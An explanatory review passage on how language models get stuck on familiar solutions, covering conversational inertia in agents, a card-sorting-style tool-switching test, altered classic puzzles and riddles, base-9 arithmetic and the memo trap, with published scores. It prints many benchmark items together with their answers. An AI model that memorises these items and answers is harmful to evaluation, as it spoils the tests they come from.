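Models also tend to repeat themselves in conversations that weren't designed to mislead them. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) measured how similar a model's final answer in a conversation was to its previous reply. The similarity was usually high, and about the same whether the earlier part of the conversation was sound or misleading. Most failures in these conversations started from something in an earlier reply.

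The past-success rule doesn't fit this behaviour, because a model that copies bad replies as readily as good ones isn't responding to past success. The copying may still look like a set, so an experimenter who wants to show that a model has formed a set has to show that earlier success affects its replies, for example by comparing a history of solved problems with a history of failed attempts.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied the same habit in agents playing games, navigating mazes and shopping online. They looked at the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. When the model produced the tenth word of a reply, for example, it gave unusually high weight to words around the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the history grew, the share of attention on those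 replies rose, while the share on the user's messages stayed about the same.

Removing part of the history helped. The researchers let the history grow to twelve rounds, then cut it back to the most recent round and let it grow again.

| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

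The scores are averages over eight environments. In the maze alone, Qwen3-8B scored 39 with the full history and 83 with periodic clearing. For Qwen, replacing the old rounds with a written summary worked about as well as deleting them, so most of the benefit probably came from removing the old replies.

Clearing the history resembles taking a break from a problem, since both make the old approach less available. But it also removes useful information, and GPT-4o-mini did better with the full history in two of the eight environments. Wan and colleagues tested small models without long reasoning, so stronger models may not benefit by the same amount.

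### Agents whose tools stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) reports the most thorough test of a set formed in context. The test adapts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people work out a rule for sorting cards from being told whether each choice is right or wrong, and the experimenter then changes the rule without telling them.

In the main version, an agent arranges meetings. It has three groups of tools for finding a free slot, A, B and C, with five tools in each. The tools take the same inputs and differ only in their names and descriptions. At any time, only one group works, and tools from the other two return only a failure message. The agent handles 90 requests in a row and keeps the whole history in its context.

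Group A works for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Ye then makes three copies of the session. In the first, A starts working again in place of B. In the second, C works for the first time. In the third, B keeps working, which provides a control with the same history. After another 25 requests, Ye splits each copy in three again, giving nine different sequences. Each model goes through 16 such sessions.

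The main measure is called set-shifting accuracy, written Φ. For each period after a scheduled change, one first works out s, the share of the agent's slot-finding calls that went to the working group. Then

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

where K is the number of periods. An agent that makes about half its calls to the working group in each of two periods gets a Φ of about 0.25. With a third period like that, Φ falls to about 0.125 even though the agent is behaving no differently. Scores are therefore comparable only between sequences of the same length.

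The next table covers the first split. A request counts as completed if the agent called at least one working slot-finding tool, used the other tools it needed, and did nothing forbidden, such as sending an email without permission.

| Model | Φ: B keeps working | Φ: back to A | Φ: new group C | Requests completed (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | .82 | .41 | .38 | 94%, 75%, 66% |
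| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | .64 | .45 | .15 | 80%, 74%, 39% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | .22 | .31 | .06 | 100%, 99%, 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | .28 | .27 | .14 | 98%, 100%, 87% |

Ye also measured the agents' rigidity by how often they kept to a single routine, calling the same combination of groups on every request in a period. MiMo and Gemini did this in 66% of periods, DeepSeek in 50% and GPT-5.5 in 9%.

### Why a low Φ need not mean failure

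GPT-5.5, a frontier model at the time, had one of the lowest values of Φ and one of the highest completion rates. It usually called the working group together with one or both of the others, which lowered the working group's share of calls but didn't stop the model from completing the work. Its Φ was about the same when nothing changed (.28) as when A came back (.27), so a failure to adapt to that change can't explain the low score.

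Calling several groups may be sensible when tools can stop working without notice, because it provides a backup. It takes extra time and calls, much as the long jar formula takes extra pouring. Leaving out the group that works is more serious and corresponds to failing an extinction problem.

How an agent interprets its tools also affects how many it calls. In a related test with five groups of storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five groups per request when their descriptions presented them as parts of one service, and about one when the descriptions presented them as rival providers.

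DeepSeek's results look much more like an Einstellung effect. Its Φ was .82 when B kept working and about half that when the working group changed. However, showing that an agent is stuck on B requires first showing that it had settled on B. Ye counted an agent as settled if at least 80% of its calls went to B in the last five requests before the split. DeepSeek met this standard in 12 of 16 sessions and Gemini in 10, but GPT-5.5 and MiMo in only 2 each. MiMo therefore failed mostly because it never formed a clear preference, not because it couldn't give one up.

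In the sessions where DeepSeek had settled on B, it left out the newly working group C on 36% of requests, and on those requests it always went back to B. Gemini left out C on 71% of requests and went back to B 93% of the time. A clearer error message, saying that a tool was temporarily unavailable, made almost no difference to DeepSeek in a follow-up with four sessions.

One recorded session shows why an agent might keep calling tools that no longer work. DeepSeek had settled on group A at the start and was still calling two of that group's tools long after they had stopped working. On one request, it noted that all the calls had failed, took a time of 1:30 p.m. from a time-zone tool instead, and drafted the email. In another session with the same request, it searched until it found a tool that worked, then proposed the same time in the same room. The test counts the first session's attempt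 as a failure, but the agent had little reason to look further because the user would have received the same proposal.

### Telling the agent when to switch

Ye then added an instruction to keep using the tool that succeeded most recently, switch to another group as soon as it fails, and avoid mixing groups. The instruction doesn't reveal which group works. The table shows the average Φ over all nine sequences and how often the agent left out the working group when that group was new.

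| Model | Φ without instruction | Φ with instruction | New group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | .14 | .86 | 18% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | .38 | .74 | 36% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | .25 | .32 | 61% → 52% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | .13 | .15 | 34% → 44% |

GPT-5.5's rise from .14 to .86 is less impressive because the model was told to do almost exactly what Φ measures, and it was already completing most requests without that instruction. Most of the improvement probably came from dropping the extra calls.

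The instruction works as a competence control for DeepSeek because it gave no new information about the tools. Once instructed, DeepSeek stopped leaving out the new group entirely, so its earlier failures evidently weren't due to an inability to find a working group. Together with the sessions in which DeepSeek had settled on B and kept returning to it, this is the best evidence so far that a language model can form a harmful set within a single conversation. Gemini also kept returning to B, but the instruction barely helped it, so it may just be bad at searching for a tool that works.

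## Famous puzzles altered so that the known answer fails

Researchers test for a mental set that a model acquired in training by altering famous puzzles. They keep most of a puzzle's wording but change a detail so that the published answer becomes wrong or needlessly long.

### The farmer's boat with three compartments

In the original river-crossing puzzle, the boat holds the farmer and one passenger. The goat has to go first, because the wolf and the cabbage are the only pair that the farmer can safely leave behind. The shortest solution takes seven crossings:

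1. Take the goat over.
2. Return alone.
3. Take the wolf over.
4. Bring the goat back.
5. Take the cabbage over.
6. Return alone.
7. Take the goat over again.

People usually get stuck on the fourth crossing, since bringing the goat back looks like a step in the wrong direction.

In Williams and Huckle's version with a three-compartment boat, one trip is enough. The compartments keep the wolf, the goat and the cabbage apart during the crossing, and nothing stays behind on the bank, so the wolf can't eat the goat and the goat can't eat the cabbage.

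The old seven-crossing solution would still get everyone over safely, so this is a critical problem, and a model that repeats that solution uses six more crossings than necessary.

*GIM*, a collection of 820 original problems from Meta, instead adds weight limits and a dove to the puzzle, so the textbook solution no longer works and the solver has to track five interacting constraints. Meta kept all the problems private until it had tested the models, so the models could not have learned the new answer in training.

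Altered puzzles that are easier than the original give clearer evidence of an Einstellung effect than harder ones like this. A solver who can handle a puzzle that takes seven crossings should have no trouble with one that takes a single crossing, unless the familiar solution interferes.

### Monty Hall without the open door

In the original Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door and has a 1/3 chance of being right. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens an empty door from the other two and offers the player the remaining one. The host can do this whether or not the player picked correctly, so the first door still has a 1/3 chance. The other closed door has the remaining 2/3, and the player should switch.

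In Williams and Huckle's version of the Monty Hall problem, the host opens no door, so each of the three doors still has a 1/3 chance of hiding the prize, and switching doesn't improve the odds.

This answer assumes that the offer to switch isn't a clue. If the host made it only to players who had picked the right door, switching would always lose. But nothing in the question suggests that switching helps.

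Claude 3 Opus's advice to switch would not lower the player's chance of winning, since both doors are equally good, but the model's reason for switching is wrong.

### The golden sheep

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) includes a version in which following the familiar advice lowers the player's chances. Behind the three doors are a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep, which the player wants because a billionaire has lost it and would pay a great deal to get it back. The host knows where the car is but can't tell the two sheep apart.

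The player picks a door. The host then looks at the other two doors and opens one that has a sheep behind it, choosing at random if both do. The player sees that it is the ordinary sheep. Should the player switch?

| First pick | Chance of this pick | Chance that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
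| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

If the player has picked the golden sheep, the host can't open the door with the car and has to show the ordinary sheep. If the player has picked the car, the host could show either sheep. Adding up the last column gives a 1/2 chance that the host shows the ordinary sheep. Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a cause once we have seen its effect, then gives

P(golden sheep picked | ordinary sheep shown) = (1 × 1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

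The companion paper, *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026), shows that staying wins two times out of three, so a player who follows the famous advice to switch halves their chances.

The host behaves just as in the original problem, so the car is again behind the other closed door with probability 2/3, but the player no longer wants the car. A model could do the whole Monty Hall calculation correctly and still answer "switch" because it failed to account for the changed goal. That failure would differ slightly from reciting "switch" without calculating anything, but the final answer would be the same in both cases.

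Avena and colleagues tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with and without extended reasoning, and asked every question four times. Several models answered that the player should switch.

The golden sheep was one of 20 counterintuitive probability questions, on which the models averaged 0.59 out of 1. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best, at 0.84. On 50 ordinary exercises from an Italian university textbook, the models averaged 0.96. The counterintuitive questions may just be harder, and most of them have no famous wrong answer for a model to repeat, so the gap doesn't measure an Einstellung effect.

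Avena and colleagues retold classic paradoxes as different stories with the same mathematics. The models were almost perfect on nearly all of the classics in their usual wording, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average when the story changed. The known method would still have worked, so the models had evidently relied partly on recognising the problem. Some of the stronger models recognised the originals despite the new stories, so the true dependence on familiar wording could be larger.

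### From a handful of questions to a controlled test

Williams and Huckle's questions are now mostly of historical interest, since reasoning models were already handling them much better within a year.

The collection was also small, with 30 questions, only 12 of them logic puzzles according to *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025). The collection showed that models could fail in this way, but not how often they did or how much of the failure came from knowing the original versions.

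Larger tests followed in 2025. RoR-Bench, released in April, changed a phrase in elementary-school problems, and the performance of leading models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 fell by up to about 60%. In July, Malek and colleagues released Unpuzzles, which also has a competence control.

They started with 97 well-known puzzles from the internet and made the smallest edit to each that would make its answer obvious. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

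The chameleons can't all become one colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, and so would their difference. That is possible only if two of the starting counts differ by a multiple of three, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4.

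The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can then meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings every chameleon is maroon.

The models did much worse on the easy, altered versions than on the original puzzles. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 79% of the originals and 18% of the altered versions. OpenAI's o3 had the smallest gap, solving 88% of the originals and 74% of the altered versions.

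Four people also read the models' solutions and looked for material from the original puzzles. By their counts, o1 got 39 of the 97 altered puzzles wrong. Of those wrong solutions, 32 contained such material, including 22 that were almost identical to the original solution. For GPT-4o, 63 of 78 wrong solutions contained it. This is good evidence that the old solution was involved in most of the errors, because poor logic alone would not explain steps from a different puzzle.

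A correct answer can also carry over reasoning from the original puzzle. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes by adapting the argument about remainders. It showed that this argument doesn't rule out an all-maroon island, but it didn't show that the chameleons can reach that state. It never mentioned that they could do so by pairing off.

### The same logic in a new setting

For the competence control, Malek and colleagues chose 64 altered puzzles with simple answers that a computer could grade. They had models rewrite each one with a different setting and vocabulary, then checked the rewrites and edited some of them. For example, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The solution is still to pair off the two equal groups.

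| Model | Original puzzle | Altered puzzle | Altered puzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

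All nine models did 5 to 19 percentage points better in the new setting. The logic was the same, so the familiar wording probably caused that part of the failure. For o3 the difference is only about three puzzles, but all nine models are unlikely to have improved by chance.

The control also shows that memory of the original puzzles explains only part of the problem. In the new setting, o1 still failed 41% of the puzzles that Malek and colleagues considered trivial, compared with 50% in the familiar wording.

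The safest conclusion is that familiar wording lowered these models' scores by at least 5 to 19 points. We don't know what caused the remaining errors. Some models may have recognised the old puzzle behind the football fans, as happened with the disguised paradoxes. They may also overcomplicate anything that looks like a mathematical puzzle, whether or not it is familiar, or some of the questions may be less obvious than their writers thought. Only recognition would be an effect of the particular puzzle.

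### Twenty-five puzzles with 149 variants

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) took their method for *PHANTOM RECALL* from Colin Fraser, a statistician who had been posting slight variations of familiar problems online to show how models failed on them. They collected 25 classic puzzles and wrote 149 variants by hand, altering numbers or conditions to change the answer. Of the eleven models they tested, the leading ones solved the originals almost perfectly.

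On the variants, o3 did best, answering 89 of 149 correctly (60%). Gemini 2.5 Pro got 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 got 54% and GPT-4o got 30%. Human graders scored the answers.

The comparison between o3 and GPT-4o suggests that a reasoning model can avoid many of these errors. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o failed, GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 failed, and both failed on 57. But they are different models, so reasoning may not account for all of the difference.

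Some of the variants are harder than they sound. In one, a man calls his dog from across a river, and the dog crosses without using the bridge or getting "a single fur wet". The answer to the well-known riddle is that the river is frozen, but the variant takes place on a hot day with heavy rain, and the man is soaked.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to limit the possible answers. The rewritten river question is whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. A river doesn't freeze on a hot day, so the intended answer must be that the dog is bald and has no fur to get wet. A person could easily miss this new trick in the open-ended version, so a model that misses it hasn't necessarily been misled by the old one, the frozen river.

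The researchers tried adding instructions to the prompt for five small open models. The main instructions were to use no external knowledge and to make no assumptions about missing information. Others were to leave out commentary and return only a structured answer.

| Model | Original prompt | With added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Phi 4 | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9% | 35.6% |
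| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1% | 27.5% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, or about 7 to 15 more puzzles out of 149. The instructions contain no hints about particular puzzles, so the models must already have been able to solve the extra ones, at least some of the time. However, the formatting instructions may have helped only by making correct answers easier to grade automatically, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the other instructions.

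The paper attributes most of the errors to recalled solutions and needless elaboration. Its detailed counts don't really test this, because they cover types of faulty steps, such as unsupported assumptions and insufficient evidence, that a model could also make on an unfamiliar puzzle. A more useful count would be how often the wrong answer was the published answer to the original puzzle.

### Riddles without the trick

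The June 2026 riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues tests people as well as newer models. It has 30 pairs of riddles, each with an original and an altered version. In one pair, the original asks what has keys but can't open locks (a piano), and the altered version asks what has keys and *can* open locks (a locksmith, for example). In another, six people each take one of six eggs, but one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so the remaining egg is the one nobody took.

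Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times, in a new conversation each time. The prompt asked for one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. It agreed closely with a human grader on a sample of 240.

The models did much better on the real riddles than on the altered ones, averaging 84.9% and 50.7%, while people did the reverse. The models also differed greatly from one another, and these differences are easier to see alongside how well each model could continue the riddles from memory.

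| Model | Riddles continued almost word for word | Real riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 74% | 51% |

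The three models that remembered the fewest riddles did worst on the original riddles but better on the altered ones than every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, solved 57% of the altered riddles, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 solved 35%. We would expect this if knowing the answer to a riddle makes it harder to answer the altered version.

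General ability is a weaker explanation for the link between memorising a riddle and failing its altered version, because the analysis compares how well models remember individual riddles as well as how they perform overall.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. It recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the altered versions. The researchers estimate that it looked for a trick in only 3% of its answers to the altered versions, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.6. So a model can have a riddle memorized and still detect that the question has changed. The study doesn't show why this model did. Its developers may have trained it on altered riddles, or it may be better at checking the details of a question.

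### Were the people and the models doing the same task?

The human participants don't seem to have known many of the riddles. Each answered three real and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit. Of the 600 answers, the researchers dropped only 8 because the person already knew the riddle, and another 19 because the answer was missing or unclear. Participants solved only about half of the real riddles, as one would expect if most were new to them.

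The models' training data, on the other hand, included many of the riddles. All nine models could continue "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" almost word for word. They therefore had a set for particular riddles, while most of the people had at most a general expectation that riddles have tricks.

The human score of 80.5% shows that most people can answer the altered riddles, but it doesn't show that people resist a familiar answer better than models do. The chess players who knew the smothered mate did badly at that. For a fair comparison, researchers could teach people the original riddles and their answers, then test them on the altered versions a few days later.

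People adapted to what each question required. They looked for a trick in 63% of the real riddles and 12% of the altered ones, even though both kinds were mixed together. The models looked for one in 83% of the real riddles and 50% of the altered ones.

A few of the altered riddles are also doubtful. One original gives the phrase "Railroad Crossing, look out for the cars" and asks, "Can you spell that without any R's?" The trick is to spell the word "that". The altered version asks for a spelling without any T's, and the official answer is no, because "that" contains a T. But someone who takes "that" to mean "Railroad Crossing" could truthfully say yes, so the altered version still depends on the old trick. However, one such question in 30 could not produce a gap of 34 points, and the gap remained when the researchers graded the answers more strictly.

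The biggest limitation is that all nine models ran without extended reasoning. A model that must give a definite answer immediately has little chance to notice a changed word and reconsider. In *GIM*, most of the lowest-ranked configurations were models without an internal reasoning step. In Avena and colleagues' study, reasoning usually helped on the counterintuitive questions but made much less difference on the textbook ones. The riddle results therefore describe models' quick answers, and the same models might do much better with extended reasoning.

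### The strongest models of late 2026

Scores on such tests rose quickly for a while. On the 97 altered puzzles, GPT-4o solved 20% and o3, released about a year later, solved 74%. The next year, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86% of a different set without extended reasoning, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored below 50% on that set.

The best recent evidence about simple questions in general comes from Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. They wrote new questions and arranged them in families of four close variants. A family counts as reliably solved only if the model succeeds consistently on it, so one lucky attempt isn't enough.

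The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. On the stricter measure, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, so even the best models sometimes fail questions they can solve.

These scores are only indirect evidence about altered puzzles. The exam sorts its questions by the skill they require, such as simple arithmetic or recognising colours, not by whether they resemble a famous puzzle. The closest category has 52 questions whose strict instructions require a model to suppress what it would naturally write. A model could fail one of those for reasons unrelated to a remembered solution.

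The results suggest that plain text questions are now a fairly small part of the problem. Across the 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about what is in a picture, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text and symbols. A leading model with time to reason would probably answer a text question like the one about a farmer's boat with three compartments correctly on most attempts.

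Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. Some of that progress may come from how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models available in May and June got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Questions that those models happened to get wrong are likely to be somewhat easier for later models, even if the later models are no less error-prone overall.

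Kelly and colleagues' scoring method would suit altered puzzles well. Most studies of these puzzles report an average over single attempts, and an average of 86% could mean that a model always fails on the same few riddles or that it occasionally fails on any of them. A model that always gives the old answer to a particular riddle is much more likely to have a mental set for it than one that gives that answer occasionally. Fascendini and colleagues asked each question ten times, so their data could already show which happened.

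## Tasks with changed rules and sayings with changed endings

A counterfactual task changes a rule that covers a whole class of problems, for example by asking for addition in base 9 instead of base 10. Dropping one remembered answer can be enough to solve an altered puzzle, which changes a single problem, but it doesn't help with thousands of possible sums. The solver has to adapt a method it already knows and use the adapted version every time.

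### Adding in base 9

In base 10, the digits of a number, from right to left, give the number of ones, tens and hundreds. In base 9, they give the number of ones, nines and eighty-ones, and the only digits are 0 to 8. The table shows how to add 27 + 62 in each base.

| Step | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right column | 7 + 2 is nine: write 9 | 7 + 2 is nine: write 0, carry 1 |
| Left column | 2 + 6 is eight: write 8 | 2 + 6 + 1 is nine: write 0, carry 1 |
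| Answer | 89 | 100 |

We can check the second answer by converting to base 10. In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. They add up to 81, which is 9 × 9, or 100 in base 9.

The two methods differ only in when to carry. A solver who follows the base-10 procedure writes 89, which can't be right because base 9 has no digit 9. Some sums, such as 12 + 34 = 46, have the same answer in both bases, so they don't show which method the solver used.

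A solver can also get the right answer by converting both numbers to base 10, adding them and converting the result back. This method still uses the familiar addition procedure, but applies it to base-10 numbers, where it works. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) includes sample solutions by both methods for 66 + 50 in base 7, which equals 146.

### Eleven tasks from 2023

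In the best-known test of this kind, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed a rule in each of eleven tasks that language models did fairly well. They tested GPT-4 and three other models from the spring of 2023, so the scores are out of date.

A model might fail only because it missed or misunderstood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a much easier question to each task, which they call a counterfactual comprehension check. For addition, they asked which whole number follows a given one. In base 9, the number after 28 is 30, so a model that answers 29 is still counting in base 10.

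The table shows some of GPT-4's scores when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out a program's result | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
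| Giving objects' coordinates | North and south swapped | 98.0% | 71.0% | 100% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 did little better at telling which ones were, even though it could say where every knight and bishop now stood. When the researchers turned the compass by 180 degrees, GPT-4 stated the new directions perfectly but placed all the objects correctly only 9% of the time.

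Misunderstanding the rule therefore can't explain most of these failures. But passing the check is only limited evidence that a model can do the real task, because the check takes one step and the task takes several. A model that can count past 28 in base 9 may still be bad at keeping track of carries.

With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and from 60.2% to 99.9% in base 8, so the model could do much better than its first scores suggested. But a worked example both reminds a solver that the rule has changed and teaches the method, and we can't tell from this experiment which of the two helped.

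Wu and colleagues think that general reasoning and memorised habits coexist in the models. Most scores under changed rules were above chance, and models that did well on the usual version of a task tended to do better on the changed version too.

### Other number bases since 2025

GPT-4's successors soon did better with unusual bases. In a small experiment in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, solved every number problem in every base tested.

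In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues reported a harder test in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* They gave eight open reasoning models additions and multiplications in base 7 and base 10, with numbers of one to ten digits. Each model had 32 attempts at every problem. All the models solved every base-10 addition at least once, but on average they failed all 32 attempts on 40% of the base-7 multiplications.

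That contrast combines two changes, and long multiplication is hard in any base. But more multiplication problems went unsolved in base 7 than in base 10, so the base itself also seems to matter.

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 4 of 50 three-digit additions in base 7 at the first attempt and 49 of 50 at least once in 32 attempts. If it had an independent 8% chance on every attempt, we would expect it to solve about 93% of them in 32 attempts (1 − 0.92³²). A single attempt can therefore be misleading, because the model could do these sums, but very unreliably. It can't always have added in base 10, because then it would have given the same wrong answer each time.

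The same model failed all 32 attempts at base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, which suggests that it lacks the skill but doesn't prove it.

These were fairly small models, and Liu and colleagues limited the length of their answers. A leading model of late 2026 would very probably add two-digit numbers in base 9 correctly, so only long calculations or less common rule changes are still likely to be useful tests for such models.

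### The memo trap

A memo trap asks for an unusual ending to a well-known phrase, so reciting the phrase gives the wrong answer. Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu submitted the idea to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. This pattern, called inverse scaling, is unusual because models generally improve with more parameters and more training. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest and its eleven winning tasks.

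One of the 936 items reads: *Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow*. The model doesn't write anything. Instead, the researchers look up the probabilities it assigns to two possible endings, "heavy." and "fonder.", and calculate

P(heavy) / [P(heavy) + P(fonder)]

The model gets the item right if this is more than one half, so guessing would score 50%.

A small model can pass this test where a larger one fails, even if it follows the instruction no better. Suppose a large model has learned the proverb well and gives "fonder" a probability of 0.60 and "heavy" 0.20. "Heavy" then gets 0.25 of the two words' combined probability, so the model fails. A small model that has barely learned the proverb might give "fonder" 0.02 and "heavy" 0.03, perhaps only because "heavy" has just appeared in the prompt. Its share for "heavy" is 0.60, so it passes.

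The models in the contest were trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ arithmetic operations. In most model families, accuracy on the memo trap fell steadily as models got larger. In two families, Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM, accuracy rose slightly at the largest sizes, but both still started above chance and ended below it. GPT-4 also scored below chance, and lower than every GPT-3 model.

Human contractors checked a sample of the items and agreed with the official answer every time. McKenzie and colleagues note that "fonder" might not be a mistake if a model is starting a longer ending that finishes with "heavy". They suggest putting a full stop after each option to rule this out, and the item they print already has one.

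Performance fell as model size increased, which is good evidence that memory caused the errors. Larger models are generally better at following instructions, so they should have done better if the task were just hard. Similarly, the models that had memorized the fewest riddles did relatively well on the altered versions.

### Did still larger models recover?

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of the eleven prize tasks, performance fell with model size, then rose again in large enough models. On the memo trap, PaLM's performance recovered too little to return to chance. A single worked example in the prompt made the curve of performance against size either U-shaped or flat on all the prize tasks. As with base 9, an example may help partly by clarifying the task.

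GPT-4's 2023 score, which came after that work, showed no recovery on the memo trap. The scoring method is also poorly suited to reasoning models, because it measures which ending a model would choose without a chance to reason. A better test of current models would let them reason and then write out the whole saying.

A leading model of late 2026 would probably end the proverb with "heavy" when asked to, judging by the top scores on Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions. But the exam doesn't test sayings in particular or compare models of different sizes within a family.

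Inverse scaling with size still occurs on some problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared 31 models and found 115 benchmark problems, 7.7% of the total, on which smaller models beat larger ones. It attributes this to larger models reasoning too much rather than to memorised answers. The very large average difference it reports on those problems is inflated because the researchers selected problems that showed a difference.

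*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) likewise found smaller models ahead in a minority of comparisons between models that work with images, especially on questions about spatial relations across several pictures. Neither study used memo traps, so neither tells us whether today's larger models are more likely to recite. (A separate problem, also called inverse scaling, occurs when the same model does worse after reasoning for longer, as in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025).)

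### New values for π and the speed of light

Another prize-winning task redefined π as 462 and required the model to give the first digit of π. The correct answer is 4, but a model that ignores the new definition answers 3. In every model family, the largest model did worse than the smallest.

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, turned this into a larger study of 19 models. They gave new values to 15 mathematical and physical constants and similarly changed units of measure, for example by making a minute 100 seconds long. A constant's new value was either an arbitrary number or the value of another constant, so π might become 4.5, 500, −10 or Planck's constant (about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴).

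The questions had three levels of difficulty. For π, the easiest question asked for its first digit, the next for π times 3, and the hardest for the Earth's surface area. The researchers call an answer anchored if it would have been correct before the change.

The next table shows the number of anchored answers when each constant was given the value of a very different constant. Each level had 15 questions, and the models wrote free-form answers. The last column shows how many of the hardest questions each model got right when the constants had their ordinary values.

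| Model | Anchored: first digit | Anchored: one step | Anchored: several steps | Several steps, ordinary values: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 70B | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Llama 405B | 4 | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 10 | 7 | 11 | 8 |

The larger models returned to the old value more often on the hardest questions. On the one-step questions, the larger Llama models did so less often, and the largest did so only once, so it could evidently use a new value when the question was simple. The numbers are small, though, and the two larger Llama models differed by only three answers on the hardest questions.

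Part of the effect of size arises because Llama 8B had learned fewer of the original answers, so it had fewer to return to, and because it refused more often. When the models wrote freely without examples, refusals made up an average of 56% of wrong answers for Llama 8B, 39% for Llama 70B and 1% for Llama 405B. Refusals don't count as anchored, so they may also explain part of the gap between the two larger models. Knowledge can't explain that gap, because the 70B model had learned slightly more of the hardest answers than the 405B model had.

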